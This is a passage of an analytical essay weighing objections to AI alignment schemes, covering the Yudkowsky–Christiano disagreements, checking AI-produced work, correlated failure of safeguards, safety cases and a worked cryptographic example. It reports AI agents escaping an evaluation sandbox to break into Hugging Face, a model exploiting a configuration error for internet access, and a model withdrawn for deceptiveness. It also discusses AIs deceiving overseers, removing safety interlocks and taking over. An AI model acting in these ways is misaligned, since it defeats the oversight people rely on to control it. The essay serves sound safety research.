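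The need to succeed on the first critical try also limits this argument. Some hopes are about how the world turns out, for example that AI systems learn to think in roughly human ways. Developers don't have to choose between these hopes, and any that comes true could save people who hadn't counted on it. Other hopes are schemes, and developers who have five schemes and one try must pick one or find a way to combine them. Christiano seems to have mainly the first kind in mind, since he expects a lot of the chance of survival to come from "easier worlds". His own research assumes that almost everything goes badly.

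### Checking what an AI proposes

Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't safely rely on checking an AI's plan for a pivotal act, because the plan would depend on facts they don't know. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because he thinks checking research is much easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 than to find those factors, and easier to test a computer chip than to design one.

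But checking a piece of work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for people. If an AI can design a machine a thousand times more complicated than anything people could design, people may not be able to check it either.

How hard a claim is to check also depends on what kind of claim it is. Anyone can confirm that a number has factors by looking at an example, because the claim is only that something exists. The claim that a plan won't lead to a disaster covers everything that could happen. A single flaw would refute it, and people could often recognise the flaw if someone showed it to them, but failing to find one proves little. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake, which Kempe hadn't been trying to hide.

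Yudkowsky's argument has a gap too. He points out that you couldn't fully check the plans of someone as clever as you who was trying to fool you. That is true, but companies still catch some dishonest employees by auditing them. He says in his disclaimers that he isn't asking for certainty, so showing that checks are incomplete isn't enough. He also needs to show that people would miss nearly every fatal plan, even with other AIs helping them look.

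The 2026 evidence on checking is less favourable to Christiano. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for AI agents that write software, reliably verifying solutions has become harder than producing them. The paper's reasons are that people never fully spell out what they intend, so a test can't check all of it, and that training widens the gap between passing the test and doing what they wanted. The result is striking because software is easier to test than most things. It doesn't show that people would find it easier to write the code themselves.

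Alignment research written by AI is likely to be harder to check than software. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on failures that already had an objective benchmark, and Christiano's claim looks right in that setting. A new theory of why a superintelligence would be safe has no such benchmark.

Christiano also expected AI systems to become superhuman at research and persuasion around the same time, with a slight advantage in research. Developers using debate could then get useful research from AIs that couldn't yet manipulate every judge. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so it was still far from being able to manipulate every judge.

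### People who care about dogs

In item 19, Yudkowsky writes that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory data to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than just its inputs. For example, a robot that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a clean room might come to value the picture instead of the room.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in July 2022 that people are evidence against this, and a shorter version of the argument appears in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. People care about their families and their dogs, not only about the sensations of seeing them. A genome can't contain a picture of anyone's future dog, yet people reliably grow up to care about such things. They also keep caring when their understanding of the world changes. Children still love animals after learning that they are made of cells, and physicists still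 love their families after learning quantum mechanics. So some mechanism must make a learning mind care about real things, and the commenter suspects that it uses fairly crude rewards.

This parallel argument works well against the claim that learning from rewards can never make a mind care about the world. An opponent could object that human minds evolved and AIs won't, but flight also evolved in animals, and aeroplanes can fly without having evolved.

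A reply in the same discussion distinguishes between a mind caring about something, caring about something outside itself, and caring about a particular thing outside itself. Even in the last case, the process that produces the mind may lead predictably to certain targets without anyone having chosen them. Humans show that this much is possible, but nobody picked dogs as a target and then succeeded in making people care about them. If we treat evolution as the designer and passing on genes as its target, the design failed, because most people don't care about spreading their genes as widely as possible.

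The first commenter explains this failure by arguing that rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them. Early humans thought about other people and food but never about genetic fitness, so there were no thoughts about fitness for rewards to strengthen. This suggests that developers might do better than evolution if they choose a target that the AI already has a concept of. Both sides eventually agree that developers would need to be able to steer the process towards a target of their choice.

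Yudkowsky had already written in item 19 that people ended up caring about their surroundings at least partially. He claimed that nobody knows how to produce this effect on purpose, and the existence of dog lovers doesn't refute that. But it gives researchers a working example to study, which is some reason to think the problem is less hopeless than he made it sound.

### Faces and corporations

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes the broadest criticism, though it does not reply to Yudkowsky's list in particular. It addresses a three-step argument: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future.

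Part of the second step is the idea that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that if a description of what people want leaves out one component, such as boredom, the best future by that description might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever produce one. People can leave out a whole component when they write a description from memory, while a system trained on many examples tends to make smaller mistakes.

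Grace's comparison with generated faces shows that something need not be hard to learn just because leaving out one part would ruin it. The comparison is less convincing for AIs that act on what they have learned. A program that imitates photographs is built to produce typical faces, but an AI that searches for the best possible future may choose one far from any example it learned from. A commenter on Grace's post adds that anyone can see whether a face looks right, but testing whether an AI has understood someone's values is much harder.

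Grace then applies all three steps to corporations. A corporation pursues goals that differ from humanity's. It can do things that no single person could, and it gains money and influence over time. By the same reasoning, corporations would be about to destroy humanity. They cause real problems, but people don't usually consider them a threat to human existence. Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, aren't clever enough, or aren't coherent enough. She says that if one of these differences saves us, the argument about AI has to include it.

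The most obvious explanation for why neither corporations nor governments have wiped out humanity is that both depend on people. A corporation or government that set out to kill everyone would need help from employees or soldiers who would also die, and it can't think much faster than they do. Government control of corporations is a weaker explanation because it doesn't cover governments themselves, which are also powerful organisations with their own goals. No higher government keeps them in check, and some have killed millions of people.

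An AI that could run its own factories and power stations wouldn't have this limitation. Grace's comparison therefore defeats an argument that relies only on AI being goal-directed and somewhat more capable than the most capable person (her definition of "superhuman"), but not one that includes a reason the AI would no longer need people.

Item 2 of Yudkowsky's list is such a premise. It says that a sufficiently capable AI could become overwhelmingly powerful without human infrastructure, and describes how one might order proteins by email and use them to build microscopic machines. The comparison with corporations doesn't refute this item, but it shows how much the rest of the argument depends on it. Christiano disputes the item directly. He thinks that before any AI can defeat humanity with such machines, other AI systems will either have killed people in a more boring way or have transformed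 human research. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

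## What an objection that hits all schemes equally is still evidence for

After hearing the arguments on both sides, a reasonable person might give an objection to every alignment scheme a 50% chance of being right. That probability affects what developers should do, even though it is far from a proof that alignment is impossible.

### The same ranking with lower chances

Suppose schemes A, B and C would have a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of working if the objection were wrong, and no chance if it were right. If the objection has a 50% chance of being right, their chances fall to 20%, 10% and 5%, and A is still twice as likely to work as B. In general, if the objection has probability *q* of being right, it multiplies every scheme's chance by 1 − *q*, so it can't change their order, and it is a mistake to reject A for B because of it.

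The objection lowers the chance that at least one scheme works. If the three schemes succeed or fail independently when the objection is wrong, that chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 57%. Allowing for the objection halves this to 28%.

Now suppose developers can back only one measure, and something other than alignment has a 25% chance of preventing disaster whether or not the objection is right. A looks better than this alternative at 40%, but worse at 20%. The objection is therefore a reason to consider moving effort out of alignment, but not from one scheme to another. However, if someone's 40% for A already allowed for the objection, halving it would count the objection twice.

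A researcher choosing between A and B can ignore an objection that would defeat every scheme, because the choice won't matter if the objection is right. But a researcher who ignores five independent objections, each with a 50% chance of being right, is planning for a world in which all five are wrong, which has only a 3% chance of being the real one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't plan for a specific, unlikely world in which alignment is easy. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they will probably have guessed wrong about why.

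### When schemes fail together

Suppose each of three schemes independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34.3%, so the chance that at least one works is 65.7%.

Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that one objection defeats all three schemes, and that otherwise each has an independent 60% chance of working. Each scheme still has a 30% chance of working (0.5 × 0.6), but the chance that at least one works is now 46.8% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4³)).

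| Number of schemes | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, with a shared objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | just under 50% |

With the shared objection, the chance that at least one scheme works can't rise above 50%, however many schemes researchers add. A fourth scheme adds 10.3 percentage points if all the schemes are independent, but only 1.9 if they share the objection. If the objection didn't apply to the fourth scheme, that scheme would add 5.3 points even with only a 10% chance of working.

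These figures hold only if developers can recognise a scheme that works or use all the schemes together. If they have to pick one blindly, their chance of success is 30% in both cases, so extra schemes don't help.

Defence in depth, which OpenAI lists among its core safety principles, means using several safeguards at once so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion, but if they always fail together, it is 10%.

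Dung and Mai then check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They find that the three cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. These techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three depend on work being easier to judge than to do, and an AI that learned to deceive early in training could undermine all of them.

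Debate and representation engineering look more complementary. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Representation engineering doesn't need a judge, and debate might expose an AI that is deceiving its developers. Dung and Mai recommend studying whether the two can work together. They also think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do, which fits the example of the 10% scheme.

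Their analysis is exploratory and records whether a technique has a weakness, not how likely that weakness is to matter. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. But an AI trying to get past its safeguards could look for a case in which they all fail, so failures might coincide more often than they do in ordinary accidents.

Failures can also spread from alignment to other safeguards. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four ways humanity could survive: the science is too hard for AI ever to become extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the AIs whose goals would. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

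Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that 50% is too high for the last of these, because the best tools for overseeing powerful AI may themselves be aligned AIs, which wouldn't exist if alignment had failed. If they account for half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk that everything fails rises to 9.4%.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

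All these figures depend on assumptions that could be false. In *Probing the improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue that a probability estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. They apply this to the very low estimates of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a catastrophe.

The ten safety techniques have the same problem. If there is a 1% chance that they always fail together, the risk of all ten failing is at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. That is 10 million times the estimate we get by assuming independence.

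Extreme pessimism is also hard to justify, because the objection itself may be mistaken. Suppose a universal objection implies that alignment has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that the objection is mistaken, and alignment would then have a 30% chance, the overall chance is about 3%. Greater confidence in the objection's premises would lower this figure, but a more extreme conclusion would hardly change it.

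An estimate may also leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Grossi adds a fifth, unknown way to survive with a 50% chance of working, which halves the 6.25% risk. If there are four unknown ways instead of one, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Nobody can say how many to include. But in the three-scheme example, unknown schemes can't raise the chance of success above 50%, because the objection applies to them too.

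### The point at which a scheme fails

In practice, few objections affect every scheme equally, partly because schemes may fail at different levels of AI capability. For example, an AI that can mislead a lone overseer may be unable to mislead one who also hears from an opposing AI.

Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, with a skilled person at 1. One scheme fails when an AI reaches 3, and another fails when it reaches 5. The level developers need to end the danger from unaligned AI is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8. The first scheme is then good enough in one case out of three, and the second in two out of three. The objection eventually defeats both schemes, but the second is twice as likely to be good enough.

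Dung and Mai suggest how greater capability might defeat several techniques:

| Technique | How greater capability could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | People can no longer tell whether an output is good |
| AI feedback | The new model is far more capable than the AI judging it |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Capability jumps too far for the old model to supervise the new one |
| Debate | People can no longer follow the arguments |
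| Representation engineering | No limit identified |

One objection to debate compares people judging a debate between superintelligences to gorillas judging a debate between people. Slower development would help with AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, because their main difficulty is a sudden jump in capability, but it wouldn't help judges who can't follow the debate.

In emails from November 2021, alignment researcher Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about how useful it is to raise the level of intelligence at which a scheme fails. Shah writes that many approaches don't solve the problem but do increase the intelligence an AI needs before it causes extinction. For example, if an AI only describes plans and people carry them out, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't realise what it would do. Shah thinks there is a reasonable chance that such approaches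 will keep working until AI can carry out a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky thinks this hardly helps. If the AI's plans are powerful enough to save the world, people can't carry them out safely without understanding them. If the plans are too weak to do great harm, he considers the AI about as useful as a rock. He suspects that optimists imagine an AI designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it is, but one giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

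Developers can avoid that mistake by asking whether a scheme is safe at the level of capability they need. Yudkowsky's argument shows that some tasks may need a level at which every known scheme fails, but not that all useful tasks do. Shah's ranking still matters for tasks that can be done with less capability.

### The assumption a scheme needs

Schemes also differ in what would have to be true for them to escape an objection. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Vingean Reflection*, tests a series of research plans against what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start working in many new areas, but its alignment will not carry over to them.

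Several plans rely on training to correct an AI whenever it starts to go wrong. Soares replies that the AI may gain many of its abilities outside training, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. He thinks these plans mostly assume the problem away.

Soares thinks better of Wentworth's idea that different minds may represent concepts in a common format. If they do, developers might be able to identify an AI's concepts even after the sharp left turn. Soares doubts that they do, but says the idea at least addresses the problem. He describes Eric Drexler's plan to rely on many narrow AI services as a way around the problem. The plan would work only if people could use those services to end the danger before someone built a more general AI.

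Soares admits that he is arguing with imaginary versions of these researchers and may have misrepresented them, but the comparison is still useful because their plans rest on different assumptions. Wentworth's idea depends on a claim about minds that experiments could test, while Drexler's depends partly on who builds what first. Someone who finds one assumption more likely has a reason to prefer the plan that depends on it, even though the same objection applies to both.

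### Research on the objection

If one objection threatens many schemes, finding out whether it is right may be more useful than designing another scheme. Suppose developers must choose between the three schemes above, which together have a 46.8% chance of success, and a different measure, which has a 40% chance whether or not the objection is right. Without more information, they should choose the schemes.

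If they could learn through research, in time to act, whether the objection was right, they could switch to the other measure if it was. If it was wrong, there would be a 93.6% chance that at least one of the three schemes worked. Their overall chance would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 93.6%, or 66.8%. That is a gain of 20 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from adding a fourth scheme.

Real research is rarely so conclusive, but several experiments on universal objections give useful partial answers. Measuring how persuasive AI becomes as it grows more capable, or how often reward models make extreme errors, helps people judge many schemes at once. Dung and Mai likewise consider it urgent to study how AI behaves outside its training conditions, because that behavior could undermine all but one of their seven techniques.

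Researchers might also find a way round the objection. A 10% chance of finding a repair that rescued all three schemes would add 0.5 × 0.1 × 93.6%, or 4.7 points. No repair could exist if the objection defeated every conceivable scheme, but an objection that looks universal may depend on an assumption people can change, as computer scientists discovered with consensus protocols.

### How much past failures prove

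When schemes share an objection, the failure of one is evidence against the others. In the three-scheme example, if developers properly test two schemes and both fail, the chance that the shared objection is right rises from 50% to 86%, and the third scheme's chance of working falls from 30% to 8%. If the schemes were independent, it would stay at 30%. A single success would refute the objection and raise each of the other schemes' chances to 60%.

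One argument is that researchers have looked for an alignment scheme that escapes an objection and found none, so perhaps none exists. Philosophers have studied a similar inference in physics. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory is evidence for the theory. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, states the argument for cases in which scientists have "looked intensely and for a considerable time". According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), the argument's obvious weakness is that there may be alternatives nobody has thought of, and it needs support from at least one other kind of argument.

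Alignment researchers may not have looked hard enough yet. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave an early estimate that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with 100,000 on making AI more capable. The field has grown since then, but the estimate fits Christiano's complaint that society had made little effort. He also thought MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI would probably have failed at alignment even if the problem was solvable.

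The number of attempts can also be misleading, because many versions of one idea may be little better than a single attempt. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that the newer research groups differ from MIRI but resemble one another, because their approaches draw on the same few ideas.

Even a hundred independent failures leave an important question open. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard or impossible, and the chance that each attempt succeeds is as follows:

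| Alignment is | Chance that each attempt succeeds | Probability before any attempts | Probability after 100 independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 33.3% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 33.3% | 47.5% |
| Impossible | 0% | 33.3% | 52.5% |

The failures almost rule out that alignment is easy, but they barely distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. If all hundred schemes were versions of one idea and succeeded or failed together, the probability that alignment is easy would fall only to 31%. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) deals with a related complication. It proves a version of Dawid and colleagues' result without their assumption that the number of acceptable alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is.

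For developers with a deadline, a hard problem may be nearly as bad as an impossible one. If they had time for 200 more attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, they would have only an 18% chance of finding a working scheme. Past failures are therefore better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that developers won't solve the problem in time than for the claim that nobody ever could.

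## Deciding whether the test was too strict

Many failures prove little if a good scheme would have failed the same test. When every scheme fails, the problem may be insoluble, researchers may have considered too few schemes, or the test may be too strict. To find out which, researchers can try the test on systems that people already accept as safe enough. They can also make the AI weaker until some scheme passes, or name an assumption that would rule out the failure story and ask whether anyone can defend that assumption.

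### Trying the test on familiar systems

One way to check whether a standard is too strict is to apply it to something people already accept. In 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived, but the same thing could happen at night over a city and kill everyone on board. That failure story is plausible for every twin-engine airliner, so all of them fail a worst-case standard, yet people still fly in them. This check works like a parallel argument, but it tests a standard instead of a line of reasoning.

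An objector can reply that a crash kills hundreds of people, while a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. That is a good reason to use a stricter test for AI, but a stricter test also changes what a failure means. Suppose half of all schemes are good, and that every bad scheme and 98% of the good ones fail the test. A scheme that passes is certainly good, so it makes sense to aim for a pass. But a failure only lowers the chance that a scheme is good from 50% to 49.5%, so it is hardly evidence that the scheme is bad.

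The test should also reject unsafe systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). A test that would have approved the setup used in July is too lax, even if it also rejects many good schemes.

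### Making the AI weaker

Researchers can reduce the AI's capability, how hard it searches, and how much it can send to people. Suppose that in the video-scoring scheme, one plan in a million tampers with the cameras well enough to fool the viewers. An AI that considers 10,000 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is almost 100%.

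If developers can tolerate a 1% risk, the scheme passes at 10,000 plans, but they then have to ask whether such a limited search is useful. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 is on average about 3.9 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of ten million about 5.3. That difference won't matter for some tasks, but for others only the bigger search would find a plan that works.

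If no setting passes the test, the test is probably too strict. For example, if someone can describe how even an AI that only chooses between two lunch menus could fail, their objection isn't really about superintelligence.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Good results from small runs don't guarantee that the large one will be safe, but they can show that the safeguards work in at least some cases.

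### When every algorithm looks doomed

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that when all his algorithms seem to fail, he first tries to design a new one that handles the difficulties in the existing failure stories. If he can't think of one, he adds detail to the stories and looks for contradictions, as he did with the AI that simulated every atom. If a story conflicts with something he believes about the world, he may turn that belief into an explicit assumption and discard every story that violates it.

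How strict Christiano's test is depends on how much detail a failure story needs. In the comments, Rohin Shah says he could raise the same worry about any scheme, that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. Christiano doesn't accept this universal objection as a failure story, because it doesn't explain how anything bad happens.

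Shah then offers a template in which developers train a model but overlook some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else but fails when that circumstance arises. Christiano says he starts from roughly this point, then asks what the rule is and what about the circumstance makes the model kill people. He may also try to rule out the story by showing that, instead of the dangerous model, training would produce one that does better in training or is easier to learn.

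He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so at some point he has to decide that a story is plausible enough. Shah says he couldn't reproduce that judgement himself. Two careful breakers could therefore disagree about whether a scheme has failed, and the verdict may depend partly on how soon the breaker stopped asking for details.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gives the strategy-stealing assumption, which he had set out in 2019, as an example of an assumption he might add. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces and an extra piece never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could place a piece anywhere and then use that strategy as if they were second.

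Applied to AI, the assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AIs could use a similar one and gain influence in proportion to their resources. For example, if an unaligned AI could build factories and invest the profits, people with aligned AIs could too. If people and their aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

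The assumption rules out stories in which developers build an aligned AI as capable as any unaligned one, but people still lose. Without it, even a perfect alignment scheme could fail the test.

It is easy to think of ways the assumption could be false. For example, an AI that doesn't need air or food could release a deadly virus, and people couldn't copy that strategy without killing themselves. Anyone who relies on the assumption has to argue that defences against such attacks will be good enough, or that people will have enough of a head start to prevent them. These arguments depend on weapons and economics as much as on AI, so specialists in those fields can help assess them.

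Another commenter, Holtman, thinks alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. His example is an AI with safety interlocks, which limit its capabilities in specific ways to make it easier for people to control. The AI might take actions that remove the interlocks if it wrongly predicted that those actions would leave its hardware untouched and produce more paperclips than any alternative. Holtman assumes that the risk of this mistake is very low.

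His assumption is easier to test than strategy-stealing, because researchers can run simulations and count how often trained models make such mistakes. But it is also closer to assuming that the scheme works. Assuming that the AI will never do anything disastrous would rule out every failure story and leave the builder with nothing to do. An assumption is useful only if somebody could believe it before knowing whether the scheme succeeds.

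### Explaining why nothing works

If Christiano can't think of a new algorithm, he may aim for his second kind of success and combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment could be impossible. A good account would describe a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable and show what causes it.

One commenter on *My research methodology* tries to describe how every scheme that uses AI assistants to help align stronger AIs could fail. Suppose that no model is both capable enough to be useful for this work and simple enough for people to trust without help from another AI. Developers would eventually have to rely on an assistant that nobody can check. The commenter adds that evolution produced no creature with both properties on the way from the first mammal to humans. This is weak evidence because evolution wasn't selecting for that combination, as the commenter partly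 concedes. But the story turns a general worry into a specific question about whether any model has both properties.

Another commenter compares Christiano's approach to a method for writing programs automatically. The computer proposes a program, searches for an input on which it fails, and adds that input to a list. It then looks for a program that handles every input on the list, and repeats. If no program can handle the whole list, the task is impossible, and the list shows why. Alignment researchers can only say that they have run out of ideas, whereas a computer can sometimes prove that it has considered every program.

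The results of these checks point towards different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accepted systems with similar stakes fail too | The test is too strict |
| Even a very weak AI fails | The test is too strict |
| Weak AIs pass, and stronger ones fail for reasons that vary from scheme to scheme | Researchers have considered too few schemes |
| Weak AIs pass, stronger ones all fail for the same reason, and no defensible assumption removes it | The problem may be insoluble above that level |

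In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of success, based largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. But feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the method, and he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter.

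In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, invited the public to play builder. It received 197 proposals for getting an AI to report what it knows and gave prizes to 32 of them, but none solved the problem. Later that year Christiano, Neyman and Xu published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about arguments that fall short of proof. Such an argument treats events as independent until someone points out a connection between them, as people do when they estimate the chance that two coins both land heads. In 2024 Wu and Hilton, also at ARC, compared ways of estimating how often a small language model gives an output too rare to show up in ordinary sampling, and their methods did better than simple sampling. This work could help researchers estimate how often a rare failure happens, but it isn't an alignment scheme, so it doesn't settle whether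 Christiano's estimate was right.

### How much risk to accept

Yudkowsky has already relaxed the requirement a long way, to a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If the death toll were exactly a billion, everyone alive would face a risk of up to about 6%. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial hazard shouldn't expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. On MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that almost all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that getting from there to under 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

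Engineers in other dangerous industries usually make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

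Engineers also limit which failure stories count. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers specify the conditions in which a system will operate and usually ignore contrived situations it wasn't designed for. They also tend to consider intended use rather than deliberate attacks. A breaker looks for the stories that these rules exclude. Long doubts that the rules carry over easily to advanced AI. Unlike a car, an AI agent may find a way out of the conditions its developers planned for. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model did so on a small scale when it used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

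Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit their tests, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pausing a run when monitors detect serious misbehaviour. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with limits that would block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

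Models can fail OpenAI's newer tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. A test that one model passes and its successor fails may still be too strict, but it does not reject every model.

It is much harder to show that a model meets a particular level of risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that a model has learned to do well on them. Even if test results were completely reliable, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, while ruling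 out a rate above 50% would take only five. But Yudkowsky thinks developers will get only one try with an AI that could kill everyone, so even his very tolerant threshold requires evidence other than repeated trials of such an AI.

### Lowering the bar too far

Developers who keep relaxing a test until something passes will eventually approve something unsafe. Suppose a relaxed test gives each unsafe scheme a 5% chance of passing. If developers try 20 such schemes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They can reduce this danger by choosing the standard before they see the results and by retesting any scheme that passes.

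OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves room for judgement. Competition adds pressure to relax the standard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk didn't increase. Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has met its own standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

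Even a test as strict as a mathematical proof can be too lax. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) warns that the term "provable security" can mislead, and discusses a cipher invented by Michael Rabin. It encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could always decrypt such messages could also find the primes, which is extremely hard when they are large.

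But the same proof shows how to break the cipher if an attacker can get the owner to decrypt a chosen number. Suppose *n* is 77. The attacker squares 10, divides by 77 to get a remainder of 23, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave this remainder, so the owner could answer with any of the four. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now knows both primes. Rabin's proof is correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can ask for decryptions.

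Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raises this problem in the comments on *My research methodology*. He notes that cryptographic systems with security proofs have turned out to be vulnerable, and asks why this history doesn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replies that theorists can usually describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that practical systems stay vulnerable mainly because people don't make security a priority. He proposes checking this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guesses that somebody already knows of a serious weakness in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

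An earlier attack on SSH gives Dai's worry some support. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed how to recover small pieces of an encrypted message, years after researchers had published security proofs for repaired versions of the protocol. The proofs assumed that each message arrives whole. A real program decrypts the length field first and then waits for that much data, so an attacker can learn something about the message from how long the program waits. Theorists could easily have described this attack once they thought about the length field, but the proofs hadn't led them to do so.

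Christiano also doubts the analogy is close, because cryptographers must defend against enemies who already exist, while alignment researchers are mainly trying not to create one. But he doesn't want developers to rely on a proof alone. Before they use an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he wants them to test it on inputs designed to make it fail. He also wants them to change the training in the worst ways they can think of that still leave the argument for alignment intact, and then check whether the model stays aligned.

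## Judging a scheme by what any scheme could achieve

Another way to avoid an impossibly strict test is to ask a scheme to do only what some scheme could do. Stated exactly, a scheme *S* meets the relative success standard if, for every world *w*:

if some scheme works in *w*, then *S* works in *w*.

A worst-case standard requires *S* to work in every plausible world. The relative standard requires this only in worlds where some scheme works, so a world where nothing works can't count against *S* or any other scheme. To reject *S* under this standard, a breaker has to describe a world where *S* fails and something else succeeds, so the builder also learns what to try next.

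An objection that defeats every possible scheme therefore doesn't count against any particular scheme in this test. But if no scheme works in any world, every scheme meets the standard, including one that trains the AI at random, so the test couldn't distinguish better schemes from worse ones.

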